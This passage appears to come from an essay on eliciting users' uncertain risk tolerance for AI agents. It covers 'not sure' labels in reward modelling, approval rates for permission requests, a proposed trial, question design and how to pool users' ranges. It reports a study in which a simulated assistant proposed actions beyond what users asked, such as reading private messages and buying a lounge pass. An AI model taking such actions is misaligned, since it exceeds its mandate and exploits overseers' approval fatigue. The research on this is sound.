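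The developer should store "not sure" as a separate answer, although dropping it would be simpler. If the developer drops these answers, the reward model will still score both options, and nothing in the data will show that it should defer. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of RLHF's success to clear human preferences and warns that ambiguous labels can make the results much worse, which is a good reason to keep Marta's forced answers out of the clear comparisons.

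### Asking isn't neutral

Benavoli and colleagues' model assumes that people are equally likely to err in either direction. But when real agents ask for permission, people mostly err towards approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

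Thirty-five participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about one of the seven excessive actions, they approved it 67% of the time. People who were asked to approve or refuse every action in the day approved 40% of the excessive ones. In a third group, a model screened the actions first, and people approved 46%.

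The 67% somewhat overstates how often people who set rules let excessive actions through, because those who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests they would have refused. If we count everything that happened under their rules, 148 of 245 excessive actions (60%) went ahead, which is still the highest share. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group instead of at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, nothing here suggests that people who choose "ask me" keep their doubts until they have to decide. Perhaps they felt they had dealt with the risk when they set the rule.

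Programmers seem no more careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, and that in August 2026 the company began making automated checks the default instead. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and the company had a product change to justify. But if a developer handles Marta's doubt with frequent approval requests, the agent will probably still do nearly everything it proposes.

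The second agent could ask a better question by reminding her of her doubt. At a risk of 0.4%, it could tell her that she wasn't sure about risks in this range, and that on her own figures going ahead could leave her anywhere from 62 hours worse off to 71 hours better off. The developer also shouldn't use her later approvals to lower the estimate of $L$. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

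### A randomised trial of familiarisation

Experienced users give agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users may have learned that the risk is small or that they mind it less than they thought. They may also have tired of approval requests, and cautious people may have stopped using the agent. Usage data can't separate these causes, but a randomised trial could at least show the effects of explanation and practice.

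The trial would vary three things independently, which makes eight groups.

| What varies | Half the participants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Full description, with check questions and feedback | A few sentences |
| Repetition | Range questions about four other agents first | Straight to the main question |
| Starting number | "Would you accept a yearly risk of 0.1%?" | "Would you accept a yearly risk of 10%?" |

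Everyone then gives a range and a switching point for the same agent, and gives both again two to four weeks later. The starting numbers help distinguish firmer preferences from anchored ones.

| What familiarisation does | Width of the ranges | Agreement after a few weeks | Gap between low and high starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people find a preference | Narrower | Better | Smaller |
| Attaches them to an arbitrary number | Narrower | Better | As large or larger |
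| Gives them good reasons for doubt | Wider | Possibly better | Smaller |

The last row matters because a narrower range isn't always an improvement. Someone who learns that backups sometimes fail may sensibly become less sure.

A smaller gap could still be misleading. If the full explanation uses 1 in 1,000 as its example, everyone who reads it may move towards that number, and the low and high starters will agree because they share a new anchor. The example number should therefore also vary between people. It would also help to show half of each group an agent that saves 104 hours instead of 416. If familiarisation helps people find a preference, those who see 416 hours should accept clearly higher risks, even though nobody has seen both agents.

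Explanation and repetition may well have different effects. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, stating the odds hardly changed how many people withheld a ranking. We therefore expect a full explanation to narrow the ranges of people who don't know how agents fail more than those of people like Marta who can't say how bad a loss would be.

The trial would need roughly 2,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that repetition halves the effect of the starting point on a log scale, from a ratio of 2 to about 1.4. This assumes that people who start with 10% accept twice the risk of those who start with 0.1%, and that switching points typically differ between people by a factor of four. At Yan's rate of $10 for about 11 minutes, one session for everybody would cost $20,000 and two would cost $40,000. The main weakness would be dropout before the two-week follow-up, since only 237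 of the 596 Cornell students completed a second session.

### Cost

Few users will spend half an hour on a survey before they start an agent. Most could do a short version with the explanation, one check question and the two ends of the range. A paid sample would go through all six steps to show how far the short answers can be trusted.

The developer can also choose questions more carefully. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for working out in advance how often to ask each possible question within a fixed budget. In one example, all but one of the possible questions are about the same feature, so picking questions at random uses almost the whole budget on that feature. The method shifts effort to the remaining question, which reveals something new. If an option's value depends on $d$ features, the best plan never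 needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different questions. The limit is six for the three features here, which are hours saved, yearly risk and reversibility.

The plan is fixed before anyone answers, so one shaky early answer can't change the later questions, as it could in the adaptive program that searched for Amara's limit. But Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people have a single utility function plus noise. So their method would choose good questions for estimating one value of $L$, and the developer would have to add more questions to find both ends of a range.

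### Strategic vagueness

Someone might claim to be unsure to influence what the agent does. For a personal agent this is mostly harmless. Benavoli and colleagues show that honest answers are best when the assistant's only aim is to serve the person who gives them. If Marta exaggerates her doubt to be asked more often, she gets what she wanted. A user might also stay vague so that the developer takes the blame for a lost project, but the developer could address that by making users confirm the default.

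Pooled answers are more open to manipulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that standard reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function (a rule for weighing different people's interests) and can give people a reason to answer strategically when their preferences differ. For example, a user who wants a cautious default for everyone could report an enormous loss to raise the average.

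### A default that takes sides

Using approvals whenever Marta is unsure in effect decides for her, by assigning her an $L$ of 41,600 hours, the most cautious value she considers. At a risk of 0.4%, using approvals by mistake could lose her up to 71 hours a year, while letting the agent go ahead by mistake could lose her up to 62. A rule that minimised the larger of these two possible losses would let the agent go ahead at risks up to about 0.42%, compared with 0.25% for the safer default and 0.5% for her forced answer.

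None of these limits follows from Marta's preferences. It is still reasonable to start with the safer default, because she can easily undo it, and to tell her its drawbacks. The case for that default is weaker if she approves nearly every request without reading it, since approvals then take up her time without making the project much safer. The developer can sometimes avoid the problem by making the agent safer. For example, if daily backups cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.2%, Marta is sure that the agent should go ahead.

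### Combining many people's ranges

Developers need a default for users who haven't answered any questions, so they have to combine the ranges of those who have. Suppose Marta and two other invented users consider the second agent at a risk of 0.4%.

| | Implied loss in hours | Sure to accept | Sure to refuse | At 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 8,320 to 41,600 | Up to 0.25% | From 1.25% | Not sure |
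| Owen | 5,200 to 10,400 | Up to 1% | From 2% | Go ahead |
| Yusuf | 104,000 to 208,000 | Up to 0.05% | From 0.1% | Ask first |
| Average of the losses | 39,173 to 86,667 | Up to 0.12% | From 0.27% | Ask first |

The averaged range gives a sure refusal at 0.4%, though only one of the three people would refuse. It is also much narrower than the range over which they disagree. If the developer acted only when all three were sure of the same choice, the agent could go ahead below 0.05% and would have to ask above 2%, which is 40 times as high.

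Taking the median of each end gives Marta's range exactly. Yusuf could no longer shift the default by exaggerating, but an agent would go ahead for him at a 0.2% risk even though he is sure it shouldn't. The developer should therefore publish how many users are sure, unsure and opposed at each level of risk, and let people like Yusuf replace the default with their own range.
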